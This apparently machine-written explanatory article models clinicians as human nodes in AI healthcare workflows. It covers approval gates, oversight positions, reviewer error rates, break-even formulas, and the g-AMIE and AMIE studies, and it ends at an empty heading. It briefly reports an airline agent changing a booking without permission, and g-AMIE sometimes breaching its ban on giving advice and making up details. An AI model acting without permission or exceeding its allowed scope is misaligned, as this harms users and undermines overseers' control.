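# Modelling Clinicians and Other People as Steps in AI Workflows

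## What it means to treat a clinician as a step in an AI workflow

Hospitals and clinics increasingly divide work between AI software and people. The software drafts a message, reads a scan or proposes a drug order, and a clinician checks the result, corrects it or takes over. Modelling the clinician as a step in this process means describing them in the same terms as the software: what information they receive, what they may do with it, how long they take and how often they make mistakes. Before anyone depends on the system, a designer can use this description to estimate how many errors will reach patients and how long patients will wait.

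Take an invented clinic whose patients ask it to renew prescriptions for long-term drugs such as blood pressure tablets. A program receives each request and looks up the patient's medication list, last visit and recent laboratory results. It then proposes to renew the drug as it stands, to renew it at a different dose, or to hold it until the patient has had a test. A physician sees the proposal with a short summary of the evidence, and approves, edits or rejects it. Only after that does an order go to the pharmacy. (Utah has piloted AI renewals with real patients; the clinic here is made up so that its numbers can stay simple.)

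The program in this clinic is an AI agent, which means it is built on a language model, carries out a task in several steps and can use tools, in this case to search the health record. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, a primer for clinicians, says that one output from an agent may rest on dozens or even thousands of separate model runs whose content the user never sees. Here, the renewing physician reads a proposal and a summary and knows little about the searches behind them. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and clinicians in the United States in late 2025 and found no shared meaning for the word "agentic". They also found that healthcare systems sold as autonomous ran under near-total human oversight, so it was normal for a person to be part of the process.

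The clinic's process can be drawn as a workflow graph, in which each participant or program is a node and each transfer of information or authority is a link. Software developers already build agents this way. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists the types of node in common toolkits, including agents, tools, routers that choose the next branch, and human checkpoints that pause for approval. At a checkpoint, the software saves its state and stops until the person answers, which may be days later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, calls the person's review "just another node in the graph" because it reads and writes the shared state as other nodes do.

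That describes the interface correctly, but not what the person does between reading and writing. A human node in a model represents a person by what they see, what they may do, how long they take and how often they make mistakes. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that work with people, puts much of the first two into the graph by giving each human node responsibilities, permissions and a defined scope of what it can observe. A designer can specify these without observing anyone, but times and error rates have to come from watching people work.

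### The places a person can occupy

Approving proposals is only one job the graph can give a person. A person can instead supply information, as when a patient is asked whether they still take the tablets. Wu and colleagues give the example of an airline customer who wants the cheapest flights the day after their original booking. Working alone, the agent asked nothing, kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without permission. When it could ask about the cabin, it correctly booked economy. Here the person contributed before there was any output to check.

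An approver comes just before an action in the workflow. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, distinguishes drafting an order for a clinician to approve from placing the order, and recommends a human check before steps that are consequential or hard to undo. In the renewal clinic, that check comes before the pharmacy receives the order.

Receiving alerts is a different kind of work. Suppose the agent also checks blood tests after each renewal and messages the physician when a potassium level is out of range. The process doesn't wait for her answer, so an alert has no effect if she doesn't read it, and many unimportant alerts make her slower to respond to the rest.

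Workflows also send difficult cases to a person instead of letting the AI decide them, using a rule called deferral. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, proposes explicit thresholds that sort an agent's actions into those it may carry out alone, those a clinician must confirm and those it must escalate. The renewal clinic might send every opioid request straight to the physician. Her error rate on those requests will probably differ from her error rate on requests for blood pressure tablets, so using one rate in place of the other would make a model misleading.

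Finally, an auditor reviews the agent's work afterwards. A pharmacist who reads a sample of last month's renewals is too late to help some of those patients, but can notice that the agent keeps missing the same drug interaction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a similar example from radiology, where the radiologist overrides a single output and a clinical safety officer reviews patterns across many. The framework treats these as roles rather than individuals. In a small practice, one physician may hold all five roles, and the time she spends on alerts leaves her less for approvals.

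### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when they approve each action, and "on the loop" when they supervise, and can intervene in, a process that runs without them. People use these phrases loosely, partly because of their mixed origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate results, as the auditor does.

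*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's account, in which a person in the loop and a person on the loop differ in kind rather than in degree. The person in the loop is a necessary part of production, since no output appears without their contribution. The person on the loop stands outside the normal chain of events and can stop or change what it produces.

In the renewal clinic described above, the physician is in the loop. If she is ill for a day, the orders wait and some patients may run out of tablets. She would be on the loop if each proposal went to the pharmacy after 24 hours unless she stopped it. Her absence would then cause no delay, but it would let every wrong proposal through. Even if the screen and the physician are identical in both versions, a model has to record which rule applies, because the same lapse of attention produces a delay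 under the first rule and an error under the second.

Baum and Laux also conclude, against common usage, that oversight proper is done from on the loop. On their account, an approver whose click the process needs is one of its workers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, calls approval of each decision the strongest form of control, though also the slowest, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Supervision from on the loop keeps the speed but relies on vigilance, which fades. Modelling does not require settling which position counts as "oversight". Both accounts imply that a person's position alone is not enough to tell how many errors that person stops.

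Some products already combine these positions. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, a system that gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians exercise their main control before the first dose. According to Rajiva Gupta's *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* in the Hindustan Times, they set targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

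### Why the clinician is not a perfect filter

The simplest model of the approving physician assumes that she catches everything. A safety case that rests only on the statement "a clinician reviews every output" makes this assumption, though nobody would defend it as a description of a real person. *Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025) examines the assumption. The brief was funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) but does not represent the agency's official position. It describes how the clinician's role changes from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output. The clinician becomes the "final filter", and the arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently.

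They give several reasons for doubt, most of them from older research on automation. People monitor a system less well when it rarely fails. A plausible suggestion makes alternatives harder to think of, and clinicians read a suggestion less carefully when it agrees with what they already suspect. Time pressure and heavy workload worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny.

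The AHRQ brief also describes a tradeoff between saving time and catching mistakes that seems more basic than any of the psychology. Clinicians save the most time when they trust the AI too much, but they also miss the most mistakes. If they trust it too little, they re-check everything and save no time. If the renewing physician reopened every chart, she would catch more errors, but the clinic would have gained little by installing the agent. The clinic bought the agent to save time, so it has to accept that she will miss some errors.

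Incentives can also lead clinicians to defer to AI. *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and carrying the liability if the tool turns out to be right. A physician who accepts the flag may have reasoned carefully about the consequences for herself.

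Renewal requests at the Mayo Clinic give some sense of how approvers behave under ordinary conditions. *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a display of green ticks and red crosses added to the renewal screen for blood pressure drugs in two practices. The display used fixed rules, not AI, to show whether the patient's monitoring was up to date. Of 19,968 requests in 2022, 46% passed every check, but clinicians approved 90% of all requests. Even if they approved every request that passed, they must have approved at least 81% of the rest.

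Clinicians usually approved renewals whether or not the checks passed. The figures do not show that they approved four in five bad renewals, because an overdue blood test is often a poor reason to stop someone's tablets, and the project team had told clinicians that a red cross did not oblige them to act. The two practices approved 86% and 95% of requests, although nearly the same share passed the checks in each, so one clinic's figures may not apply to another.

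The broadest criticism of treating the clinician as a perfect filter is *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint published in *The Lancet* on 6 June 2026. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human-in-the-loop oversight provides more symbolic reassurance than protection. They say that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from really questioning the output, and that in many poorer countries the patient load makes continuous human review unrealistic. They add that AI can amplify existing inequities on a scale no earlier tool could, and that a scheme built around one neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

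The Viewpoint argues its case but does not estimate how many errors reviewers miss, so "symbolic" remains a claim that a given clinic could test and find false. Its point about the neutral reviewer is harder to include in a model, because a single figure for how often the physician catches mistakes is an average over patients. That figure can look good even if she misses most of the errors that affect one group. Separate figures for each group would help if the clinic has enough cases to estimate them.

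Critics disagree about the remedy. Abulibdeh and colleagues want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II wants policymakers to rely less on individual clinicians, according to a summary of his article in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Davy van de Sande and colleagues would keep the clinician's check but set four conditions for it, as listed in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical means of intervening. These conditions translate quite directly into properties of a human node, and a model that gives the physician eight seconds per proposal does not meet the one on time.

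### Four numbers for the approving physician

A first model of an approver can use four rates. The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of AI outputs reaching the person that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the person rejects, where rejecting an output includes changing it. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. The repair rate, *r*, is the share of rejected outputs that the person replaces with a correct one.

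Suppose the invented clinic handles 1,000 proposals and 40 are wrong, so *e* is 4%. The physician rejects or changes 24 of the 40, a catch rate of 60%. She also rejects or changes 24 of the 960 correct proposals, so *f* is 2.5%. She gets 36 of these 48 requests right, so *r* is 75%. The other 12 end in a different wrong order or in no order for a patient who needed one. Including the 16 errors she missed, 28 requests end badly, compared with 40 without her. She therefore reduces bad outcomes by 30%, half the reduction someone would expect from the catch rate alone.

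In practice, the counts come from labelling what people did with each output. *Kolab* (2026), a collection of 100 videos of people working with agents, uses the labels adopt, modify and reject. To calculate *c* or *f*, somebody must also establish which outputs were wrong.

A low catch rate can have causes other than automation bias. The physician may approve a wrong dose because the agent proposed it, which is automation bias, or because she would have chosen that dose herself, in which case more scrutiny of the AI will do little to help. Similarly, under-reliance, which means ignoring or only partly following correct AI output, is only one possible cause of a high *f*. She may reject a correct proposal because she distrusts the software or because she already had a mistaken belief about the drug. Experiments that give clinicians the same task with and without AI advice can separate these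 causes, but approval records from a working clinic usually cannot.

### What the model leaves out

Using any of the four numbers assumes that each request has a right answer, which is true of many renewals but not all. An 84-year-old patient whose tablets make her dizzy, for example, might prefer a higher risk of stroke to the risk of a fall. Whether to renew then depends on what she and her physician decide together, and the agent's proposal is neither right nor wrong before they talk. Parsons and Rodman, physicians from the University of Virginia and Harvard, make the general case in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept risk and own the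 outcome. A model of the workflow can record that the physician approved an order, but none of its four numbers represents her responsibility for it.

The relationship with the patient is missing too. For *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management*, Kragen, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten physicians. One said that a doctor can authorise five queued medications with a single click. Another described talking on the phone with a patient who had headaches and was wondering about a refill, and learning that the patient was not taking the drug correctly. In the invented clinic's records, that call would appear as several extra minutes spent on a request the agent might have handled correctly, so a designer who tuned the workflow on speed and the four rates would remove it.

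People can also change the process they are part of, which a node in a fixed graph does not do. When the red crosses appeared at the Mayo Clinic, some physicians asked whether a failed check made them responsible for the overdue test, and the project team had to decide what the symbol meant. In the radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patients and a clinical lead can suspend it. The renewing physician might act less formally, by persuading the clinic to take one troublesome drug off the agent's list or asking a nurse to look at the proposals first. Either change may alter both *e* and *c*, so the clinic has to redraw the graph and measure them again.

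## Drawing the workflow and the clinician's place in it

The graph starts as a list of everyone and everything that handles a case. For the invented renewal clinic, the obvious entries are the AI agent, the physician and the pharmacy. A designer can find the others by following a few real requests from start to finish and writing down who handled them, including on days when something went wrong. A receptionist types in the requests that arrive by phone. A nurse rings the patients whose blood tests are overdue. The pharmacist can query an order or refuse to fill it, and a colleague approves renewals when the physician is on holiday.

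Most of these people never open the agent's screen, so they are easy to leave out of the model. If the nurse is missing, every request that the agent holds for a test appears to be resolved without anyone acting on it. The model also overstates how many wrong orders reach patients if it omits the pharmacist. The patient may be the only person who knows whether she is still taking the tablets, yet designers tend to draw her only as the endpoint of the workflow.

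The designer then writes down what each person or program can see. The agent can read the health record but cannot access the phone call in which a patient tells the nurse that she stopped taking her tablets in March. The physician sees the agent's proposal and summary, and can open the chart if she has time. If nobody in the graph can see both the proposal and the fact that makes it wrong, the error will get through however careful everyone is. Staff may also want information that the designer would not think to show them. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse liked the idea of AI coordinating the next steps of care because it would take over a lot of organisational work, but still wanted to know what it had done.

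The permissions recorded in the graph should come from the software's settings, since the policy document can be wrong. The clinic's policy may limit the agent to proposing orders while the agent's account in the health record has permission to place them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends explicit permissions for each action, a fixed list of tools the agent may use and a log of what it did. The graph should also show people's permissions. For instance, the nurse may be allowed to hold a renewal but not to change a dose.

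Directed links show who can call on whom. The agent can send the physician a proposal, but she may have no way to ask it a question. The pharmacist may have to go through the receptionist to reach the physician.

Finally, the designer marks what nobody can undo. Often people can undo an action only until a certain moment. For example, the clinic can cancel a wrong order until the patient collects the tablets, but after that somebody has to phone her. Nobody can unsend a message that tells a patient she may have cancer. Holding a request is not always safe either, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may come to harm.

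### A formal version of the graph

HAS-Framework, which Wu and colleagues published in July 2026 as the basis for HAS-Bench, represents this kind of drawing as a graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*). The set *V* contains the participants, which are either agent nodes that run on language models or human nodes. The set *E* contains the links between them. Each link has a type that specifies whether one participant may communicate with another, delegate to them, supervise them, hand over a task or intervene. The health record and the pharmacy's software would be part of the shared environment, whose current state is *s*, rather than nodes.

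Each participant *i* has an observation function *Oᵢ* and a set of possible actions *Aᵢ*. At each step, the participant receives

*oᵢ* = *Oᵢ*(*s*, *h*, *G*),

where *h* is the history of the interaction so far. The participant then chooses an action from *Aᵢ*, within the permissions that the graph allows, and a transition function updates *s* and *h*. A full scenario also needs a task with a test of success, a starting state, a policy for how people take part and a method for scoring what happened.

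The observation function is probably the most useful part for a clinic. Suppose a high potassium result arrived this morning. It is in *s*, and the agent can read it, but the physician's screen shows only the agent's summary, which omits the result, so her *oᵢ* does not contain it. If she approves the renewal, a log will record a missed error, and a catch rate calculated from such cases will depend as much on what the screen showed her as on how well she reviewed it.

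Wu and colleagues divide what people contribute into three channels. Clarification supplies information the agent needs, feedback evaluates or corrects something the agent has produced, and control decides whether, how and by whom an action is carried out. Either the person or the agent can start any of them. When the agent asks a patient whether she still takes her tablets, her answer is clarification, as it would be if she had called unprompted to tell it. A physician who tells the agent that its summaries leave out kidney function is giving feedback.

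The same words can belong to different channels, so the framework classifies each event by its effect. An event that settles what happens to a pending action is control. If it doesn't do that but evaluates existing output, it is feedback. Any other event is clarification. A physician who changes the dose on a waiting order is therefore exercising control, although she might describe it as correcting the draft.

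The formalism has no term for a person's times and error rates. The policy for how people take part is the natural place to add them.

### Why an approval gate is not enough

Wu and colleagues contrast their graph with the usual way of adding a person, an approval gate late in the process. A gate gives the physician some control and perhaps a little feedback, but she can't use it to supply a missing fact before the agent commits to a proposal. It also leaves out everyone who doesn't approve things, so a designer who drew only the gate for the renewal clinic would have nowhere to put the nurse's phone call.

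Even gates are uncommon in some settings. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform for connecting AI models to email, databases and other services with little or no programming. Only 167, or 2.78%, had a detectable human check between the model's output and an external action. In 1,592, the output could reach the outside service directly. These workflows are shared templates, many probably demonstrations, and few hospitals would run one unchanged. But they suggest that a designer who starts from a template will usually have to add the human steps.

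In one workflow that Tang and colleagues examined closely, a language model drafts content and a person receives a request by email or chat to approve it. Approved content goes to publication, rejected content goes to a separate branch, and a request that nobody answers in time goes to a manager. A clinic could copy this design. Drawings of approval steps often omit the path for unanswered requests, though a good share of cases may follow it on a busy day in a clinic.

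Some toolkits go further and treat people and models as interchangeable. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for building agents that work on open mathematical problems. A mathematician can take the place of any model in the graph, and the run pauses until they submit an answer. This suits mathematics, where a proof is equally good whoever wrote it. But an order for a prescription drug must come from someone with the authority to issue it, so a clinic's graph has to attach permissions to the person as well as to their position in the graph.

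Adding links does not necessarily improve the workflow. Each one takes somebody's time, and in Wu and colleagues' simulations, extra channels sometimes made the results worse.

### Confirming each action or delegating it

Once the links are in place, the designer has to decide how much the agent may do without asking. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November, proposes a gradient of five levels. At the first level, informational support, the AI supplies facts. At the second, advisory decision support, it recommends what to do. At the third, human-confirmed execution, it prepares an order or message for a person to release. At the fourth, bounded delegated action, it acts within set limits without a person authorising the case at the time. At the fifth, adaptive autonomous management,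 it manages care over time and can adapt what it does.

Two of the boundaries matter most. The first is between advice and human-confirmed execution, where the AI begins to prepare things that can take effect. A prepared order is one click from the pharmacy, while a recommendation has no effect unless someone reads it. Liu and Liu therefore require the click to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Some existing approval screens would probably not meet this standard. One doctor said that a physician can authorise five queued medications with a single click. That click is explicit, but it is doubtful whether it is informed or specific to each drug.

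Human-confirmed execution becomes bounded delegated action when the agent no longer needs permission for each case. The renewal clinic as first described is human-confirmed. If proposals instead go out after 24 hours unless the clinician stops them, the action is delegated, even if she looks at nearly all of them, because her silence does not authorise anything. In a model of the confirmed workflow, her catch rate applies to every proposal, but in the delegated one it applies only to those she opens in time, so the clinic needs a separate figure for how many she opens in time.

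Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action in a particular workflow, so a product has no single level. The renewal agent might have delegated authority to remind patients about blood tests but need confirmation for every order. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, divide the work by patient. The AI acts autonomously on some cases and supports the clinician on the rest. A clinic that combines the two approaches has more entries to fill in but gets a more accurate graph.

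Liu and Liu record these decisions by adapting the scope of practice, which sets out what a clinician's licence allows. Their version lists what the AI may do and under what conditions. When those conditions fail, they want the clinic to withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. They regard greater autonomy as optional and think some uses may properly stay at advice or confirmation. Nobody has yet tested whether two people would assign the same system to the same level, and Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of this.

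Naming the autonomy levels in words is safer than using numbers. HAS-Framework has five levels: full automation, minimal human input, equal partnership, agent-assisted work and human-driven work. Liu and Liu's gradient also labels its levels with the letter A and a number, but it runs in the opposite direction, so "A1" means full automation in HAS-Framework and only advice on the gradient. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* adds a third numbering. Readers could therefore disagree about what a contract allows when it permits "level 2" autonomy, depending on which scale they have in mind.

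### g-AMIE, drawn in full

Google's g-AMIE is a good system to draw because its designers published the whole workflow and tested it. AMIE is a research system that talks to patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. The "g" stands for "guardrailed". This version takes the patient's history but must not give individual medical advice, including any diagnosis or treatment suggestion meant for that patient. A primary care physician later reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes three AI agents and two human roles.

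| Node | Sees | May do | Passes work to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The chat and, later, the approved message | Answer, ask questions, correct the agent's summary | Dialogue agent |
| Dialogue agent | The chat so far and a running summary | Ask questions, test possible diagnoses, end the chat | Guardrail agent |
| Guardrail agent | Each draft reply | Let the reply through or rewrite it, up to three times a turn | Patient |
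| Note agent | The full transcript | Write a clinical note and a draft message to the patient | Overseeing physician |
| Overseeing physician | Transcript, note and draft message | Edit the note and message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation | Patient |

The dialogue agent conducts the conversation in three phases: it takes a general history, asks questions to help distinguish between the likely diagnoses, and gives the patient a summary to correct. The note agent turns the transcript into the four parts of a standard clinical note: the patient's account, the measurements, the assessment and the plan. The physician works in a "clinician cockpit", a screen designed with ten outpatient physicians that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can review them hours after the chat, so she and the patient need not be free at the same time.

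On Liu and Liu's gradient, the message with the diagnosis is classified as human-confirmed execution. The questions g-AMIE asks are harder to place. Each reaches the patient without a clinician's approval, which looks more like bounded delegation, with the guardrail agent enforcing the bounds.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design with actors playing patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians worked by text under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers without knowing who had taken the history. Independent physicians then rated the results.

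g-AMIE kept to the ban in 90.0% of consultations, about the same as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the physicians (71.7%). An automated grader found the correct diagnosis at the top of the list in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases, against 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians. Overseers accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They accepted the same share from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% from the physicians.

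The overseers' edits are the most relevant result for anyone modelling an approver. Across all groups, overseers thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. But independent raters found that editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Edits to the human groups' notes helped more often. The raters also judged that overseers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

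Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseers still consistently corrected details the AI had made up, and that their edits improved its follow-up plans. Some of the decline may be regression towards the mean, since a diagnosis that starts out very good has more room to get worse. Overseers and raters may also have had different clinics in mind when they decided what a good note contains. The ratings can't be used to calculate a catch rate because they don't separate drafts that began wrong from those that began right. But they are a reason to measure false rejections and repairs as carefully as catches, since an overseer can make a good draft worse.

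Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. Overseers said in interviews that reviewing was mentally demanding. A model should also include the time for follow-up consultations, which overseers requested in the remaining 6.7% of scenarios.

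Part of the difficulty was that the graph gave overseers too few options. They could send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, but they could not ask the patient a quick question or arrange urgent care directly. They complained about this, and Vedadi and colleagues accept that the overseers might have decided differently with a more flexible screen.

The percentages comparing g-AMIE with human clinicians should be read cautiously. Google built the workflow around what an AI system does well, and none of the clinicians had trained for it. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and discuss it as they go, which the ban on advice prevented. Summarizing their own study in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) say that it probably underestimates clinicians significantly and should not be read as showing that g-AMIE is better than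 they are. The results are better evidence about the arrangement of nodes and links than about the relative skill of the clinicians and AI systems placed at the nodes.

### A live supervisor instead of a later reviewer

A different version of AMIE has talked to real patients, in a workflow that places people at different steps. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care practice. This version was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, framed as things to discuss at the visit, so a physician who reviewed the chat afterwards could not have stopped a harmful remark from reaching the patient.

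The study therefore had a supervising physician watch each patient's screen over a video call throughout the chat. The supervisor stayed out of sight and was to interrupt for any of four reasons: an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, serious distress caused by the chat, potential clinical harm, or the patient's request to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different clinician, who had received the transcript and a summary, treated the patient at the appointment.

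A lapse by the supervisor, who was on the loop, lets a bad remark through, whereas a lapse by the overseer in g-AMIE, who is in the loop, keeps the patient waiting. Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole chat, which removes most of the time an AI history-taker might save. Vedadi and colleagues report that Alan, a French health company, tried an arrangement between these two with its chatbot Mo. A general practitioner had to rate every reply within 15 minutes and could edit it or take over the conversation.

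Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. They spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms that might have meant an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. The true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The practice had also screened out patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or needed emergency care, and participants knew that a physician was watching. The result doesn't show how good the supervisors were at catching serious errors, because there may have been none.

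The link to the treating clinician worked less well. Treating clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them (27%) they reported not having had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. AMIE had no connection to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. When a trainee saw the patient, the transcript went to the trainee and not to the senior physician overseeing the visit. A drawing of the intended workflow would show a solid arrow from AMIE to the clinician. Brodeur and colleagues expect better integration to help, but a clinic should put a probability on that arrow until it has checked how reliably the link works.

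### A description to fill in for each person

The American Medical Association's framework for AI agents, released in October 2026, asks practices to establish what clinical function the AI performs, what evidence supports it, what it may do under what oversight, and who is accountable, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Those questions are about the AI, but the people in the graph also need a description. The form below provides one by combining the points covered so far, and its right-hand column describes the physician in the invented renewal clinic.

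| Entry | What to write | Renewing physician |
|---|---|---|
| Role and cover | Who does this job, and who does it when they are away | Dr A; a colleague covers holidays |
| Position | Supplies information, approves, receives alerts, takes referred cases or audits | Approves; also receives potassium alerts |
| Sees | What is on the screen without further effort | The proposal and a short summary |
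| Can look up | What takes extra time to find | The full chart |
| Does not see | Facts that others in the graph have | The agent's searches; calls that the nurse has not written up |
| May do | Permitted actions, and whether each is clarification, feedback or control | Approve, edit or reject an order (control) |
| Can contact | People and programs they can reach, and how | Nurse and patient by phone; no way to question the agent |
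| Authority over the action | Whether the AI needs confirmation for each case or acts by delegation | Confirms each order |
| If there is no answer | Wait, pass to someone else or go ahead, and after how long | The order waits, with no time limit |
| Point of no return | The last moment at which someone can undo the action | When the patient collects the tablets |
| Time | Minutes per case and cases per day, from observation | Not yet measured |
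| Error rates | *c*, *f* and *r*, with the source and date | 60%, 2.5% and 75%, from 1,000 proposals |
| Other work | Other roles in the graph that the same person holds | Reads last month's sample of renewals |

Two entries in the example show problems that the clinic can fix before it measures anything. An order with no time limit can wait until a patient runs out of tablets, and a physician who audits her own approvals is likely to miss what she missed the first time.

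The form also works for people who approve nothing, although some fields will be blank. The patient's entry should record what she can tell the agent, who she can ring and whether anyone will tell her that the dose has changed. Her catch rate should stay at zero until the clinic has evidence for a higher one. A designer might expect her to notice an unfamiliar tablet, but Brodeur and colleagues point to earlier studies in which patients could not reliably perform that kind of oversight.

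## Choosing a model of how the clinician responds

Accuracy, the share of proposals a reviewing physician judges correctly, is not enough to describe her, because it can be lower for a physician who catches most errors than for one who approves everything unread. Suppose the renewal agent makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong, so *e* is 5%. The physician rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. On average, she is right about 30 of the wrong proposals and about 900 of the correct ones, an accuracy of 93%. A colleague who approves everything unread catches none of the errors but is 95% accurate, because 950 of the proposals are correct.

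Accuracy also depends on the agent. If a worse agent got 20% of its proposals wrong, the same physician would score 88% and her colleague 80%, although neither had changed how they work. A model must include at least *c* and *f* to tell these two people apart, and also *r* to predict what reaches patients.

### The error rate after review

A request can end badly in three ways. The physician may approve a wrong proposal, which happens in a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all requests. She may catch a wrong proposal but replace it with another mistake, which adds *ec*(1 − *r*). Or she may reject a correct proposal and fail to put it right, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*(1 − *r*). Together these give

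final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + *ec*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*f*(1 − *r*).

She misses 20 of the 50 wrong proposals and catches the other 30. If *r* is 90%, 3 of those 30 still end badly. She also rejects, on average, 47.5 of the 950 correct proposals, and 4.75 of those end badly. Errors therefore fall from 50 to about 28 (20 + 3 + 4.75 = 27.75).

Review removes a share *ecr* of errors and adds (1 − *e*)*f*(1 − *r*). *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies, and these are the ones the formula counts. As the agent improves, she has fewer errors to remove and more correct proposals to spoil. The two amounts are equal when

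*e* = *f*(1 − *r*) / [*cr* + *f*(1 − *r*)],

which is 0.005 / 0.545, or about 0.9%. Below that, a reviewer with these rates adds more errors than she removes. The table shows the approach to this point, assuming that she spends one minute on each proposal.

| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review | Minutes of review per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50.5 | 20 |
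| 5% | 50 | 27.8 | 45 |
| 2% | 20 | 14.1 | 169 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6 | about 2,200 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 7.3 | None avoided |

Long before review does net harm, it takes a great deal of work to prevent each error. The break-even point also depends heavily on the repair rate, *r*, which clinics seldom record. If *r* is 80% instead of 90%, the break-even point rises to 2%. A clinic might therefore gain more by having someone recheck rejected requests than by urging the physician to reject more requests.

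*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the cost of the reviewer's time. Its rule, derived for software that reads figures from financial documents, favours review only when the probability that an output is correct is below

1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error).

The rule treats the error rate after review as a fixed number, but at the renewal clinic that rate depends on *e*. With the clinic's own formula in place of the fixed number, counting each check as 1% as bad as an error raises the break-even point from 0.9% to about 2.8%. The same agent may therefore need review for a blood thinner, where a mistake can be disastrous, but not for a skin cream. The formula above does not capture this distinction because it counts every bad outcome equally.

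All of these break-even points assume that *c*, *f* and *r* stay constant as the agent improves, but they probably won't. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often targets appeared. When targets were rarer, people missed a larger share of them but raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets, and pooling several people's judgements did not reduce the miss rate.

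These people were labelling data, not checking an AI's prescriptions, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) predicts that people will also miss a disproportionate share of AI errors when those errors are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI gets more accurate. The break-even point could rise or fall as a result. If *c* drops to 30% and *f* stays at 5%, it rises to 1.8%, but if *f* also drops to 1%, it falls to about 0.4%. A clinic whose agent now errs 1% of the time therefore can't rely on values of *c* and *f* that it measured when the agent erred 5% of the time.

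### When there are only two answers

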